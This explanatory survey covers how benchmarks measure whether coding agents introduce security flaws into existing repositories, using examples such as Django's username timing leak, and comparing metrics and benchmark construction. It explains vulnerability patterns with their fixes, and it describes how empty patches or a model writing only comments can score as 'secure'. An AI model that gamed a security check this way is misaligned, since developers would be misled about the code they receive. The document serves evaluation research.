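# Changing code with language models without introducing vulnerabilities

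## What the task asks of a model

Programmers increasingly change software by describing the change they want in plain language, such as "let users log in with a password". A language model with access to the project's files then works out where the new code belongs, writes it, tests it and returns the result. The code must do what the programmer asked, and it must not give outsiders a new way to misuse the program. The second requirement is harder to check, because people quickly notice when a feature doesn't work but usually don't notice that it's insecure until somebody attacks it.

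Programmers now use language models to write a lot of code. GitHub, a website where programmers keep and share their projects, counted 110 million proposed changes in September 2026 that an AI agent had first drafted. That was over 40% of the month's total, up from 17% in March (EconoTimes, *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests*, 2026). The count is based on first drafts, so people may have rewritten some of that code before accepting it. At Google, AI generates 75% of new code, up from 25% in October 2024, and human developers review it (The Decoder, *Google says 75 percent of its new code*). But Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues say in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) that developers are checking agents' work less and less. They also cite a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers, 68% of whom used coding agents daily at work.

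### How an agent changes a program

A software project's repository contains the program's files and a record of the changes people have made to them. Each entry in that record is a commit. The lines that a change removes and adds form a patch. An agent returns a patch when it finishes its work.

In a large repository, an agent has to find the right place to make a change and learn what the surrounding code requires. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents SusVibes, a set of 186 tasks built from open-source Python projects. The average project has 236,000 lines in 1,186 files, while the average task requires changing 175 lines in one or two files.

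A language model on its own only produces text. To work on a project it needs a scaffold, the software around the model that supplies its tools and instructions. Claude Code, Codex, SWE-agent and OpenHands are scaffolds. A model with such tools is a coding agent. It can search, read and edit files, build and run the program, read the error messages and edit again. The scaffold adds the output of every tool to the model's input, so each step can build on the results of the previous one. In the SusVibes experiments an agent could take up to 200 steps.

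Programmers check a patch by running tests, which are small programs that exercise the main one. A functional test checks whether the program does what someone asked for, such as logging a user in when they enter the right password. A security test attempts a misuse and passes if the misuse fails. It looks for a vulnerability, which is a flaw that lets someone make the program do what its owner meant to prevent. An exploit is an input or series of actions that takes advantage of such a flaw.

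Two public catalogues cover these flaws. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) assigns a number to each kind of flaw. For example, CWE-22 is path traversal, in which an attacker gets a program to open files outside the folder it should stay in. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list gives numbers to individual flaws in specific products.

Zhao and colleagues expect users to be unaware of the security risks a feature carries, so they made their requests read like ordinary GitHub feature requests and did not mention those risks. They did not measure what users know, but the assumption seems fair for "vibe coding", in which people describe the result they want and barely look at the code. The agents did receive one general sentence telling them to follow good security practice, but they had to infer what that meant for each feature.

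### A password check that leaks usernames

One SusVibes task comes from Django, a framework for building websites in Python. The agent must write a function called verify_password(), which checks whether the password a visitor typed matches the one on record.

Django stores a hash of each password instead of the password itself. A hash is the output of a calculation that is hard to reverse. At login, Django repeats the calculation on what the visitor typed and compares the two outputs. The calculation is deliberately slow so that someone who steals the hashes cannot try billions of guesses. Some accounts have no usable password, for instance because their owners log in through another service. The password check should always fail for those accounts.

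SWE-agent, running Anthropic's 2025 model Claude 4 Sonnet, handled this case in the most natural way. Stripped to its logic, the function looked like this:

```
verify_password(typed, stored):
    if typed is missing or stored is unusable:
        return False                  # immediately
    return slow_hash(typed) matches stored
```

Every answer it gives is correct, but it gives one of them too soon. Django's handling of a username that doesn't exist shows why this matters.

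Before 2013, Django rejected unknown usernames almost instantly but ran one slow hash when the username was real. An attacker could tell the two apart by timing the responses, as Justin Paglierani reported in *Account enumeration through timing attack in password verification in django.contrib.auth*. Sasha Romijn, who joined the discussion of that report, measured the effect on a test site with a single user named "abbaf". She tried every five-letter name made from the letters a to f, five times each, and the real name took two to ten times as long as a wrong one. The developers then made Django run the hash for unknown names too and discard the result. When Romijn repeated the measurement with thirty tries per name, the time for "abbaf" was somewhere in the middle of the range.

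This remedy is what makes the agent's shortcut a leak. Unknown names now take the slow path, and so do ordinary accounts. An instant refusal can come only from a real account without a usable password:

| Username that the attacker types | Agent's version | Secure version |
|---|---|---|
| No such account | slow refusal | slow refusal |
| Account with a password (wrong guess) | slow refusal | slow refusal |
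| Account without a usable password | instant refusal | slow refusal |

The secure version does some useless work before it refuses:

```
verify_password(typed, stored):
    if typed is missing or stored is unusable:
        slow_hash(random text)        # result thrown away
        return False
    return slow_hash(typed) matches stored
```

Django's developers had made the same mistake. They fixed it in 2024 as CVE-2024-39329 and rated its severity "low", which seems right. Zhao and colleagues warn that a list of valid usernames helps with targeted spam, phishing and credential stuffing, which means trying passwords stolen from other sites. But credential stuffing would not work on the same login form, because the accounts that this flaw exposes have no password to guess.

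Ordinary tests miss the difference because they compare answers, and both versions answer "no" in the same cases. In the 2013 discussion, Aymeric Augustin, one of Django's core developers, vetoed a test that measures time because people run Django's tests on all sorts of busy machines, where timings vary so much that such a test would fail at random. He suggested replacing the hash function with a stand-in that records how often the program calls it. Django's *Fixed CVE-2024-39329* includes a test of this kind. It covers a login attempt without a password, an account with an unusable password, and a stored hash that Django cannot identify, and it requires exactly one call to the slow function in each case. The agent's shortcut fails this test because it makes no such call in the first two cases, but somebody had to know about the leak to write the test.

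The project contained the information the agent needed to notice the problem. In a comment in Django's login code, which is in a different file from verify_password(), Django's developers explain that the extra hash is there to reduce the timing difference between existing and non-existing users. An agent that read this comment and thought about its own early return could have seen the conflict. But the connection is easy to miss, and even people who know this type of flaw well keep missing it. A later flaw of the same type, CVE-2025-13473, turned up in another of Django's login paths, and Jacob Walls proposed putting the protection in one place in *Centralize mitigations against timing attacks targeting user enumeration*.

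Other SusVibes cases follow the same pattern with more at stake. One task, from the website editing system Wagtail, is to write a function that turns an editor's links into web page code. An agent's version copied each outside address straight into the page. The links worked, but an address can also begin with "javascript:", which makes the browser run the rest as a program. A malicious editor could therefore plant a link that takes over an administrator's session. Wagtail's own developers pass every outside address through a function that accepts only safe types.

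In a task from aiohttp-session, a library that keeps visitors logged in, the agent's code stored a session's maximum age and read its creation time but never compared the two. A login cookie stolen months earlier would still have worked. Nobody using the feature normally would have noticed anything wrong.

### How it differs from writing from scratch and from repair

*BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) sets a similar-sounding task, in which a model writes an entire web backend, the part of a web application that runs on a server, from a specification. It has 392 tasks, which combine 28 specifications with 14 programming frameworks. The benchmark runs functional tests to check whether the finished application works, and uses exploits written by security experts to try to break it.

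A model in BaxBench starts with an empty folder. It has to apply general knowledge of how attackers abuse web applications to a specification that it can read in full. An agent working in an existing repository needs the same knowledge, but whether its code is safe can also depend on files that it may never open. For example, the early return in verify_password() is harmless in a program that also refuses unknown usernames instantly. Existing code can help an agent, as in Wagtail, which already had a checking function that the agent only needed to find and call. But the agent can also introduce a vulnerability by copying existing code that is vulnerable.

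Repairing a known vulnerability is a different task. Someone has already found the flaw, and the agent succeeds if its patch removes it and leaves the program working. Zhao and colleagues count PatchEval and SEC-bench among the benchmarks that test this ability. An agent told "this function reveals usernames through its timing, fix it" does not have to suspect the leak itself, which is the hardest part of the SusVibes task. Good results at repair therefore do not show that an agent writes secure features. Sun and colleagues go further and call the ability to find, exploit and repair vulnerabilities "orthogonal" to the security of the code a model generates.

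### From Copilot to whole repositories

Research on the security of model-written code is older than coding agents. In 2021 Hammond Pearce and colleagues, in *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, examined GitHub Copilot, which at the time suggested the next lines of code as a programmer typed. They gave it unfinished programs in situations where security mattered, and *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) reports that roughly 40% of its completions were vulnerable. Because the researchers chose risky situations, the figure does not estimate the rate for code in general. The completions were also short, around 20 lines within a single file, and the study did not test whether they worked.

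Meanwhile, other researchers were testing whether models could program at all. In HumanEval, also from 2021, models write short, isolated functions. SWE-bench, by Carlos Jimenez and colleagues, uses real repositories. An agent receives a problem reported on GitHub and has to produce a patch that resolves it. SWE-bench became a standard benchmark for coding agents, but it scores only whether the code works, so the leaky verify_password() would get full marks.

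Tests that check whether the same piece of code both works and is secure began to appear in 2024. SecCodePLT tested changes of about eight lines within single functions, and BaxBench, in early 2025, tested whole applications. Later that year several groups, including Zhao and colleagues, began to build tasks from real repositories in which developers had fixed a vulnerability. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) extended this approach to seven programming languages. Each of its 150 scenarios comes in three sizes, from a single function to an entire repository.

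By then agents had become very good at writing code that works, the half of the task that SWE-bench measures. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4, running in the OpenCode scaffold, produced a working feature in 93% of SusVibes tasks. In 28% of the tasks, the feature worked and also passed the security tests.

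## Measuring success and safety together

GPT-5.4 solved 93% of SusVibes tasks and solved 28% securely, so about 30% of its working features were secure. The secure share of all tasks (28%) and of solved tasks (30%) are close because GPT-5.4 solved almost every task. For agents that solve fewer tasks, the two rates differ widely, and the same two models can rank in opposite orders depending on which rate is used.

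### Four rates from two outcomes

For each task i, let F_i be 1 if the agent's edit passes the functional tests and 0 if it fails them. Let S_i be 1 or 0 in the same way for the security check, whatever form that check takes. With N tasks and one edit for each, there are four rates to compute:

```
functional pass rate       =  Σ F_i / N
security-only rate         =  Σ S_i / N
joint pass rate            =  Σ (F_i × S_i) / N
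conditional security rate  =  Σ (F_i × S_i) / Σ F_i
```

The product F_i × S_i equals 1 only when the edit passes both checks. The conditional security rate is therefore the joint pass rate divided by the functional pass rate. This rate is undefined for an agent that never produces a working edit.

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (LSCBench for short) includes the counts behind these rates. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 attempted each of its 450 tasks once, with these results:

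| | Passes the security tests | Fails the security tests |
|---|---|---|
| Works | 113 | 297 |
| Does not work | 1 | 39 |

In 450 attempts, the model produced 410 working edits (a functional pass rate of 91.1%), 114 secure edits (a security-only rate of 25.3%), and 113 edits that were both working and secure (a joint pass rate of 25.1%). The conditional security rate, which is the share of working edits that were secure, was 113/410, or 27.6%.

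The joint pass rate is the useful measure for someone who makes one request and wants a feature ready to ship. For someone who accepts whatever passes the functional tests, as people do in vibe coding, the useful measure is the conditional security rate, which is the chance that an accepted edit is safe. The security-only rate is of little use to either.

### An empty patch is perfectly secure

An agent can avoid introducing vulnerabilities by leaving the code unchanged. *SecureVibeBench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) contains 105 tasks built from the history of C and C++ projects. Each task starts from the code just before a developer added a vulnerability, and the researchers confirmed that the known attack fails on that code. An agent that returned the code unchanged would therefore score 100% for security and 0% for function.

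Averaging the two scores doesn't help, because the idle agent would get 50%, and so would an agent whose edits all work but all introduce vulnerabilities. *Large Language Models at the Intersection of Software Engineering and Software Security* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that averages can hide a catastrophic failure in either success or safety, and recommends the joint pass rate as the main outcome.

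*Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation* (Fu, Baker and colleagues, 2024) reports a real case close to the empty patch. The paper re-examines SVEN, a training method that steers a model towards secure code. When asked to complete a function that pings a web address, the SVEN-trained model wrote only comments. This counted as a success under SVEN's own security rate because comments contain no vulnerabilities.

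That rate was the share of distinct, compiling programs that were secure. SVEN training raised it from about 54% to 72% for a small model called CodeGen. When Fu and colleagues also required the code to work, the gain shrank to 3 points, from 26% to 29%, because the training had made the model worse at writing working code. They also found that discarding duplicates distorts the old rate. If a model writes the same vulnerable program nine times and a secure one once, the old rate is 50%, although a user would get the secure program one time in ten.

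How much credit an idle agent gets depends on how the tests work. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* counts a security suite that cannot run as failed. An agent that changes nothing failed both the functional and the security tests on 754 of 762 candidate tasks, and the benchmark excludes the other eight. The paper's statement that an attempt that implements nothing passes every security test is therefore hardly true of its own tasks. Zhao and colleagues likewise kept a SusVibes task only if the code without the feature fails both kinds of test. This is why Claude Fable 5's security-only rate is barely above its joint pass rate. Even so, 40 of the 2,700 edits by the six models on LSCBench did not work and still passed the security tests. The results alone cannot show whether those programs resisted the attack or were broken in a way that kept the attack from reaching them.

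### What separate scores can and cannot tell

Some widely quoted figures measure only security. *AI-generated code security has stalled at 56%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Veracode, a software security company, tested more than 100 models and found an average security pass rate of 56%. The article compares this with the share of programs that compile, about 100%. Compiling is a much weaker requirement than working, so the share of programs that both work and are secure could be well below 56%.

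If the functional pass rate F and the security-only rate S are both known, they confine the joint pass rate to a range:

```
max(0, F + S − 1)  ≤  joint pass rate  ≤  min(F, S)
```

The upper limit holds because an edit that passes both checks also passes each one. For the lower limit, suppose the failures overlap as little as possible. A share 1 − F of the edits then fails only the functional tests and a different share 1 − S fails only the security tests, leaving a share F + S − 1 that passes both. If 80% of edits work and 56% are secure, between 36% and 56% are both. If only 40% work and 56% are still secure, the range is 0% to 40%, which is too wide to be of much use.

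Claude Fable 5 passed the functional tests on 91.1% of its edits and the security tests on 25.3%. Given those rates, the share of edits that passed both could be anywhere from 16.4% to 25.3%. The actual share was 25.1%, close to the maximum, because only one of the edits that failed the functional tests passed the security tests. The joint pass rate can't be calculated from the two separate rates, so a benchmark has to record both outcomes for each edit.

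### When the two scores disagree

In the SusVibes experiments, Zhao and colleagues ran Claude 4 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, also from 2025, in SWE-agent:

| Model | Functional pass rate | Joint pass rate | Conditional security rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.0% | 11.8% | 20.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.3% | 6.5% | 35.5% |

Claude delivered nearly twice as many working, secure features as Gemini, but Gemini's working features were more likely to be secure. Claude's edits worked but were vulnerable in 45% of all tasks, compared with 12% for Gemini.

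The conditional rates don't establish that Gemini writes more secure code than Claude, because each rate covers only the tasks that the model itself solved. Claude solved about 106 of the 186 tasks, while Gemini solved 34. If the tasks that are easy to solve are also easy to solve securely, Gemini's rate was measured on an easier set of tasks.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 easy and 100 hard tasks, and any model's working edits are secure 40% of the time on easy tasks and 10% of the time on hard ones. A weak model that solves only 50 easy tasks has a conditional security rate of 40%. A strong model that solves all 200 tasks has a rate of 25%. The strong model's rate is lower even though both models have the same security rate at each difficulty level and the strong one produces 50 secure edits to the weak one's 20.

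SusVibes has some of this pattern. About 23% of Claude's working edits were secure when the reference patch, the project developers' own solution, changed a single file. When it changed several files, only 2 of Claude's 19 working edits were secure. But single-file tasks made up 85% of the tasks Gemini solved and 82% of those Claude solved, so the number of files explains little of the gap between them. Other kinds of difficulty might explain more.

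A fairer comparison uses only the tasks that every model solved. Zhao and colleagues did this for four models and averaged the results over three scaffolds. On these shared tasks, 18.3% of Claude's edits were secure, compared with 30.4% of Gemini's. Gemini still leads, which is decent evidence that its working code was safer on tasks of this kind. But the weakest model's results limit the number of shared tasks. Gemini solved 34 tasks in SWE-agent, 37 in OpenHands and 24 in Claude Code, so the comparison covers a few dozen tasks at most, all of them solved by a model that failed four-fifths of the benchmark.

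The selection effect shrinks as models complete more tasks. On LSCBench, 271 of the 450 tasks were solved by all six models, and restricting the comparison to those tasks changes each model's conditional security rate by at most one percentage point.

The joint pass rate has a weakness too, because models can get the same score while failing in different ways. On LSCBench, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3 have similar joint pass rates of 18.0% and 16.4%. DeepSeek produced working edits for 73.6% of tasks, and 24.5% of those edits were secure. Kimi produced working edits for 91.3% of tasks, but only 18.0% of those were secure. DeepSeek therefore has much more room than Kimi to raise its joint pass rate by getting more tasks to work. Reporting the functional and joint pass rates together lets readers see this difference and compute the conditional rate.

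### Several vulnerabilities in one task

So far S has stood for a single check, but one feature can go wrong in several ways. A web application that stores passwords, opens files by name and searches a database could have a different flaw in each part. Sun and colleagues handle this with a product. Let V be the set of vulnerability classes that a task could plausibly give rise to, and let S_v be 0 if the tests detect a flaw of class v and 1 otherwise. Then

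```
pass^sec  =  average over tasks and attempts of  ∏ (F × S_v),  for all v in V
```

F appears in every factor, but the repetition has no effect because F is always 0 or 1. The product is 1 only if the program works and the tests detect none of the listed flaws. An application with safe password storage and safe file handling still scores 0 if its database search is open to attack.

Requiring code to avoid every tested weakness seems right, since an attacker needs only one way in. But it makes scores depend on how many weakness types a benchmark tests in each task. An agent that avoided each of three weaknesses 90% of the time, independently, would avoid all three only 73% of the time. SusVibes labels 92% of its tasks with a single weakness type, so its joint pass rate is not directly comparable with that of a benchmark whose tasks each cover several types.

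A perfect score would not prove that a program is secure either. Sun and colleagues point out that a security test can miss a flaw of the class it targets and does not check for other classes. If every failed test corresponds to a real flaw, the true joint pass rate cannot be higher than the measured one.

### Several attempts at one task

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same request can produce a secure edit on one attempt and a vulnerable edit on the next. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced HumanEval, popularised a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts works. To estimate it for a task, researchers generate n attempts, with n at least as large as k, and count the number c that work:

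```
pass@k  =  1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
```

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the probability that k attempts drawn from the n all fail, so subtracting it from 1 gives the probability of at least one success. The benchmark's score is the average of this probability over tasks. The paper shows that computing 1 − (1 − p)^k from the success rate p = c/n gives a biased estimate.

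Fu and colleagues adapted the formula to security in two ways. For secure-pass@k, they replace c with the number of attempts that both work and are secure. For secure@k_pass, they draw only from the working attempts and ask whether at least one of those drawn is secure.

Suppose that an agent makes ten attempts at a task, of which six work and two of those six are also secure:

| Measure | k = 1 | k = 3 |
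|---|---|---|
| pass@k | 6/10 = 60% | 1 − C(4,3)/C(10,3) = 97% |
| secure-pass@k | 2/10 = 20% | 1 − C(8,3)/C(10,3) = 53% |
| secure@k_pass | 2/6 = 33% | 1 − C(4,3)/C(6,3) = 80% |

The figures for k = 3 look much better, but they are hard to achieve in practice. Chen, Tworek and colleagues note that pass@k describes the best of k attempts, as picked by an oracle that already knows the tests. A programmer can sometimes pick out a version that works by running each one. To pick out a secure version, they would need the security tests, and someone who had those would probably have mentioned the risk in the request.

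A user who has only functional tests could generate three versions and pick at random among those that work. In the example, this gives a secure result 32% of the time, up from 20% with a single attempt. More attempts would hardly help, because only 33% of working versions are secure. Both Zhao and colleagues and *Last Secure Code Benchmark* report results for k = 1, on the grounds that people who vibe code expect the first answer to be right.

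secure@k_pass can also mislead, because Fu and colleagues set it to 0 for any task on which no attempt works and then average over all tasks. With a single attempt per task, this average equals the joint pass rate, the share of tasks on which the edit is both working and secure. Claude 4 Sonnet would therefore score 11.8% on SusVibes, although 20.7% of its working edits were secure. The measure behaves like a conditional rate only when researchers make enough attempts to get a working edit on nearly every task.

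### Succeeding at every size

Besides the ordinary joint pass rate, LSCBench has a stricter one that counts each of its 150 vulnerabilities as avoided only if the agent's code works and is secure at all three task sizes.

Claude Fable 5 falls from 25.1% to 12.0% on this measure, and Kimi-K3 from 16.4% to 2.0%. The paper concludes that securing a vulnerability at one size is no evidence that a model has understood it completely. That is fair for Kimi, which wrote secure code at one or more sizes for 47 vulnerabilities but at all three for only 3. Claude did so at one or more sizes for 57 and at all three for 18. If Claude's successes at the three sizes were unrelated, it would have avoided fewer than 2% of the vulnerabilities at all three, so its 12% suggests some consistent knowledge.

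### Which flaws count as newly introduced

An edit should not be penalized for a vulnerability that already existed. An edit introduces a vulnerability if some misuse of the program succeeds after the edit but did not succeed before it. Because this definition depends on what an attacker can do, it can cover flaws in old lines of code. Suppose that a project has a function that opens any file by name, and that the program only calls it with fixed names. If an agent adds a feature that passes it names typed by visitors, the agent has introduced a path traversal vulnerability, even though the unsafe function is years old.

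In most benchmarks S covers one known vulnerability per task, the one that the project's developers once created, so a different flaw in the agent's code would go unnoticed. Chen, Huang and colleagues tried to catch such flaws in SecureVibeBench. They sort every edit into one of four groups:

- **Incorrect:** the edit behaves differently from the developers' patch on at least one of the project's tests.
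- **Correct but vulnerable:** it works, but the known attack succeeds.
- **Correct but suspicious:** it works and the known attack fails, but static analysis, a search of the source code for risky patterns, raises a new warning.
- **Correct and secure:** it works, the attack fails and there is no new warning.

The joint pass rate is the share of edits in the last group, with S defined more strictly than by a replayed attack alone. The best combination tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in SWE-agent, reached 23.8%. Its functional pass rate was 46.7%, so about half of its working edits were secure. The scheme does not record whether incorrect edits were secure, so it can't give a security-only rate, but that rate would be of little use.

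Whether a warning counts as new depends on which version of the code is the baseline. The study's main results compare the code after the agent's edit with the code before it, and by this standard 4.9% of edits were suspicious. When the baseline was instead the code after the developers' own patch, the figure fell to 2.6%. For the other 2.3% of edits, the developers' version set off warnings too.

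The researchers prefer the first comparison because a security problem endangers users no matter who wrote it. That comparison is the right one for deciding whether to accept an edit. The second is better for judging whether agents are more dangerous than the people they replace, and it also removes warnings that any reasonable version of the feature would trigger. Removing those warnings matters because static analysis is unreliable. When the researchers checked 120 flagged pieces of code by hand, about half were harmless.

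The choice of baseline affects which kinds of flaw appear, as well as how many. In the first comparison, four of the five most common warnings concern memory errors, such as freeing the same memory twice. In the second, the most common warning is for sending sensitive data without encryption, which ranked fifth in the first.

### Severity

A score of 0 or 1 treats the Django username leak, which its developers rated "low", the same as the Wagtail link that could take over an administrator's session. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) criticises this kind of counting with two examples scored on CVSS, a standard severity scale from 0 to 10. Server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server send requests to systems that outsiders can't reach, scored 9.3, while unused code that complicates later repairs scored 4.8. When findings were weighted by severity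 and by the number of models affected, 11 of the study's 17 kinds of flaw made up about 80% of the total. The study adds that CVSS scores are only a starting point, since they often assume the worst possible attack.

*SecCodeBench-V2 Technical Report* (2026) builds severity into the score. A task counts once if its vulnerability is of medium severity, twice if high and four times if critical:

```
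score  =  Σ (weight_i × success rate_i) / Σ weight_i
```

Suppose an agent succeeds at eight medium tasks and fails at two critical ones. Its plain success rate is 80%, but its weighted score is 8/(8 + 8), or 50%, because each critical task counts as much as four medium ones. The weights are a judgement call, as nobody has shown that a critical vulnerability does four times as much harm as a medium one. The report sensibly gives an unweighted score as well.

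### Security as a constraint

The joint pass rate gives equal weight to two very different failures. If a feature doesn't work, the programmer has to try again, but a working feature with a hidden vulnerability may stay in production for years. One alternative is to set a minimum security standard and compare function only among the agents that meet it. For instance, a company might reject any agent that leaves a working but vulnerable edit in more than 15% of tasks, then choose the one with the highest functional pass rate from the rest.

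On the SusVibes figures, this rule excludes Claude 4 Sonnet and picks Gemini 2.5 Pro, while a limit of 50% would admit both and pick Claude. An agent that does nothing satisfies every limit, but it loses to any agent that meets the limit and gets something done. However, a strict limit may exclude every agent. On LSCBench, even DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the model with the fewest such edits, produced them in 56% of tasks. The joint pass rate is more useful for tracking progress while agents are this far from acceptable, but a constraint is closer to how a careful organisation would decide what to deploy.

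Fu and colleagues apply the same idea while the model is writing. They give the generating software a list of conditions the code must satisfy, such as checking an array index before using it or calling a safe function instead of an unsafe one. The conditions cover only security, so the researchers still need secure-pass@k to find out whether the code works.

For agents, *Large Language Models at the Intersection of Software Engineering and Software Security* proposes three conditions in addition to F and S. An edit should leave existing features intact, comply with the project's policies, and pass in an environment that other people can reproduce.

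### The same name for different quantities

The names of these measures are a trap for anyone comparing papers. "SecPass" means the joint pass rate in SusVibes and the security-only rate in LSCBench. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RealSec-bench*, a benchmark of Java tasks, use "Secure@k" for security alone, while the very similar "secure@k_pass" of Fu and colleagues looks only at working code. *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors* (2026) shortens the latter to "sec@k_pass" and also reports SVEN's old security rate. With one attempt per task, the main names correspond as follows:

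| Quantity | Names |
|---|---|
| Functional pass rate | FuncPass (SusVibes, LSCBench), pass@1 (Fu and colleagues, RealSec-bench) |
| Security-only rate | SecPass (LSCBench), Secure@1 (RealSec-bench) |
| Joint pass rate | SecPass (SusVibes), Func∧Sec (LSCBench), C-SEC (SecureVibeBench), secure-pass@1 (Fu and colleagues), SecurePass@1 (RealSec-bench), pass^sec (Sun and colleagues) |
| Conditional security rate | S given F (LSCBench) |

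Security percentages can be ambiguous even when stated plainly. The summary of the SusVibes paper states that 57% of Claude 4 Sonnet's solutions are functionally correct but "only 11.8% are secure". The 11.8% is a share of all tasks, but a reader could easily take it as a share of the working solutions, of which 20.7% are secure. With any such percentage, it is worth checking whether the denominator is all edits or only the working ones, and whether a broken edit can count as secure.

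## Building test tasks from real vulnerabilities

To test an agent, researchers need a project, a request for a change, and tests for both function and security. Many recent benchmarks build these from vulnerabilities that the developers of real projects introduced and later fixed. The fix shows where the vulnerability was and what a safe version looks like, and the mistake is one that programmers really make. The researchers remove the feature that contained the vulnerability, ask an agent to write it again, and check whether the same vulnerability comes back.

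### Finding a fixed vulnerability

For SusVibes, Zhao and colleagues started with about 20,000 records of vulnerability fixes from two existing collections. About 2,000 concerned Python projects. The researchers kept about 450 in which the project used Python 3.7 or later and the fix also changed the project's tests. Developers who fix a vulnerability often add a test that attempts the misuse, and that test can then serve as the task's security test. For example, when Django's developers fixed the username leak, they added the test that counts calls to the slow hash function.

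C and C++ projects are another source of tasks. Google's OSS-Fuzz service runs open-source programs on huge numbers of malformed inputs to find ones that crash them. A dataset called ARVO collects more than 5,000 of the resulting vulnerabilities, each with an input that triggers it, known as a proof of concept. Researchers can run an agent's version of the program on that input, and if it crashes, the flaw is back. *SecRepoBench* (Shen, Dilgren and colleagues, 2025) contains 318 tasks built from ARVO, and Chen and colleagues used ARVO and OSS-Fuzz to build SecureVibeBench. These tasks cover a limited range of flaws, because inputs that crash a program mostly reveal memory errors, such as reading past the end of an array, and would never reveal a login form that leaks data.

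*Last Secure Code Benchmark* takes 115 of its 150 vulnerabilities from CVE-Factory, a collection of public vulnerabilities with working test environments. The other 35 come from Java applications that five security experts modelled on flaws in their own companies' code. To choose the public vulnerabilities, the researchers ranked candidates by the number of files the fix changed, the number of lines it changed and the size of the repository, then averaged the three ranks. They took the highest-ranked candidates in each language while making sure that every class of weakness appeared. The benchmark's tasks are therefore harder than tasks built from typical vulnerabilities.

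Researchers can also build a benchmark without starting from a fix. For RealSec-bench, Wang and colleagues ran the static analysis tool CodeQL on 532 Java repositories and got more than 20,000 findings. A language model and two security engineers removed false alarms, and 105 tasks remained after further checks. This method can find flaws that no developer has reported, but the mix of tasks depends heavily on which flaws the tool detects. The flaw in 56% of the tasks is log injection, where a program writes unfiltered user input into its log file. Path traversal and command injection, which are usually far more dangerous, have one task each.

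A fix that comes with a security test is the hardest part of a task to find. *AuraForge* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) has an agent write the missing tests. The agent receives both the vulnerable and the fixed code, lists the ways an attacker could reach the flaw, and writes tests that try them. The resulting collection, AuraGym, has 679 tasks from 344 repositories in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript. The team built it mainly to train agents, which takes many more tasks than testing them does.

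### Choosing the starting code

Once researchers have a fix, they must decide which version of the project to give the agent. The history of a vulnerability runs in this order:

```
version before the flaw            <- SecureVibeBench starts here
change that introduces the flaw
other changes
version just before the fix        <- SusVibes starts here, minus the feature
fix
```

SusVibes uses the version just before the fix, which is easy to find because every commit records its predecessor. An agent then deletes the feature from that version. Zhao and colleagues use the vulnerable version rather than the fixed one so that no trace of the fix stays in the code. The developers' security test is also likely to run, because they wrote it for almost exactly this version of the project.

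The drawback is that the rest of the project was developed with the feature in place. Other files may still call the deleted function, and the agent can infer a good deal from those calls about how the function should behave. Chen and colleagues object that the developers usually introduced the flaw earlier in the project's history, so the request and the surrounding code both differ from what the developers were working with when they made the mistake.

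SecureVibeBench therefore gives the agent the version of the code just before the commit that introduced each flaw. Projects rarely record which commit that was, so the researchers first used B-SZZ, the basic form of an algorithm that Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller published in 2005. It takes the lines that the fix changed and finds the earlier commit that last changed them. This is quick because it doesn't require running the code. But a fix that only adds a missing check changes no existing lines, so the algorithm has nothing to trace. The algorithm can also wrongly identify a commit that only reformatted a line as the source of the flaw.

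Sometimes a vulnerability comes from a change to code that the fix doesn't touch. Suppose a login system has the early return from the Django example, which instantly refuses accounts without a usable password. At first it also refuses unknown usernames instantly, so an attacker can't use response times to tell the two apart. Later somebody slows down the refusal of unknown usernames, and the difference in timing reveals which accounts have no usable password. The eventual fix changes the early return, so B-SZZ would blame the commit that wrote it. Testing the attack on that commit would reveal the mistake, because the attack would fail before the leak existed.

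Chen and colleagues ran this kind of check on every candidate. The proof of concept had to fail on the version before the suspected commit, succeed on the commit itself and fail again after the fix. Few vulnerabilities got through:

| Stage | Vulnerabilities left |
|---|---|
| Collected from ARVO and OSS-Fuzz | 4,993 |
| B-SZZ finds a candidate commit | 1,632 |
| Proof of concept confirms the candidate | 254 |
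| Functional tests and static analysis work on the project | 232 |
| Task is not too complex and its request is acceptable | 105 |

The proof of concept removed 84% of the candidates that B-SZZ had found. The researchers dropped every case they could not confirm, including those where the old version no longer builds, so 84% is not the algorithm's error rate. Other researchers also distrust the algorithm. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *VulContextBench*, write that tracing a fix back through history often leads to the wrong commit, and they checked all 111 of their introducing commits by hand. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) used an agent to search the history, and notes that agents narrow the gap but do not close it.

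SecureVibeBench kept about 2% of the vulnerabilities it started with, while SusVibes kept 186 of about 450 candidate fixes, or 41%. These percentages are measured from different starting points, but most of the difference probably comes from the search for the commit that introduced each vulnerability.

In return, each SecureVibeBench task is based on a real change, in the project as it was at the time. These changes average 42.5 lines, compared with 175 for a SusVibes feature, partly because the researchers removed the most complex ones. The design suits Chen and colleagues' question of whether an agent repeats a developer's mistake in the same situation. It can't show whether agents make more mistakes than people, because the developer introduced a vulnerability in every one of these tasks. For testing only whether an agent writes safe features in a large project, the simpler SusVibes method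 seems nearly as good, and it works for any language and any kind of flaw that a test can detect.

### Deciding how much to delete

Deleting only the lines that the fix changed would reveal the fix to the agent. If the fix added a three-line check of an array index, for example, the agent would have little to write in the three-line gap except a check.

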